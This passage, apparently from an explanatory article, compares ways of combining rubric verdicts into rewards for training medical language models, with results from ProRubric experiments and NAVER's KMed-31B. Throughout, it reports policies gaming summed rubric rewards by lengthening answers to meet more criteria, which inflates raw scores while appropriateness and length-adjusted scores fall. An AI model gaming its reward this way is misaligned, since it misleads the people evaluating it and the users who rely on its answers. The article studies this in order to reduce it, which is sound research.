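| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| – with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

The strongest evidence for the researchers' argument is that grouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness. But having a judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, called implicit aggregation here, matched ProRubric and was slightly ahead at 8 billion parameters, 47.6 to 45.8. In medicine, a developer could therefore get the same benefit without generating any groups. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler methods.

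Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter without restoring appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the test can't show what would happen at the original length. In a second test, which limited answers to 2,048 tokens, ProRubric won 83% of the decided medical comparisons against the weighted sum. However, the limit probably cut off many answers, which may have hurt the policy with longer answers more.

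With the weighted sum, a strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed two thirds of the gain in coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. That is less true of ProRubric, which kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness with a penalty of 0.01. For a medical developer, this may be a better compromise than the paper's main result, which uses no penalty.

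In the reweighting test, the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria and removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, but appropriateness didn't improve. This makes it less likely that the critical criteria simply had too little weight. Adding one general criterion, on whether the answer stays on topic and suits the user, recovered 8.2 points even under a weighted sum. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria measure. The result still suggests that the rubric's content matters, as well as how the verdicts are combined.

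Changing the judge affects the scores more than the ranking. Across eleven models, GPT-5.6-luna's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with DeepSeek's. Under GPT-5.6-luna, ProRubric scored 20.3, above the weighted sum (14.4) but slightly below both the original criteria in groups (22.4) and a single overall score (21.6). This is another reason to credit the change in aggregation more than ProRubric's rewritten text.

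*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that how fixed criteria were weighted and combined made little difference when rubrics only graded finished answers. The two results are compatible because only a policy in training can adapt to the scoring rule.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did better in medicine than any of these rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score of 35.1 was level with ProRubric's 34.7. However, it lost about 5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 6 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The example answers may also have come from stronger models. Even so, using a rubric to choose good examples avoided the damage caused by optimizing against one directly.

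### KMed-31B and scores adjusted for length

The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model that the Korean company NAVER described in November 2026, had to choose between a weighted sum (explicit aggregation) and one overall score (implicit aggregation). They tested both while training a version of Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer patients and clinicians. These are the results after 200 steps on HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' requests:

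| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, length-adjusted | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted | 44.57 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation achieved better ordinary scores, but its answers grew to about twice the length. During training, the policy met 89.6% of the positive criteria under explicit aggregation and 72.9% under implicit aggregation. The developers suggest that a judge giving one rating stops raising it once further details no longer improve the answer as a whole, whereas a sum rises with each additional criterion met.

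OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the adjustment, which is meant to offset the advantage of long answers. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Hard, an answer with $\ell$ characters and an ordinary score of $s$ gets

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 3.92 \times \frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

The deduction per 500 characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. The small deduction on Consensus suggests that extra length raises scores little there, so its criteria are a useful check on policies that write long answers.

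The adjusted scores imply that answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 8,700 characters for the explicit policy and 4,400 for the implicit one. A deduction of 52 points for an 8,700-character answer may be too harsh, but implicit aggregation would still score higher with a smaller one. It leads on HealthBench Hard at any deduction above 0.66 points per 500 characters, and on HealthBench Professional at any above 0.47.

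The developers chose implicit aggregation for KMed-31B. They probably ran each option only once, but the differences in length and adjusted score are large. Their result also matches the main finding of the smaller experiments, that adding up separate verdicts encourages a policy to keep adding material.

Implicit aggregation reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Without a separate reasoning step, the finished KMed-31B scored 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.59. However, its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and after the adjustment it scored 25.25 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.21.
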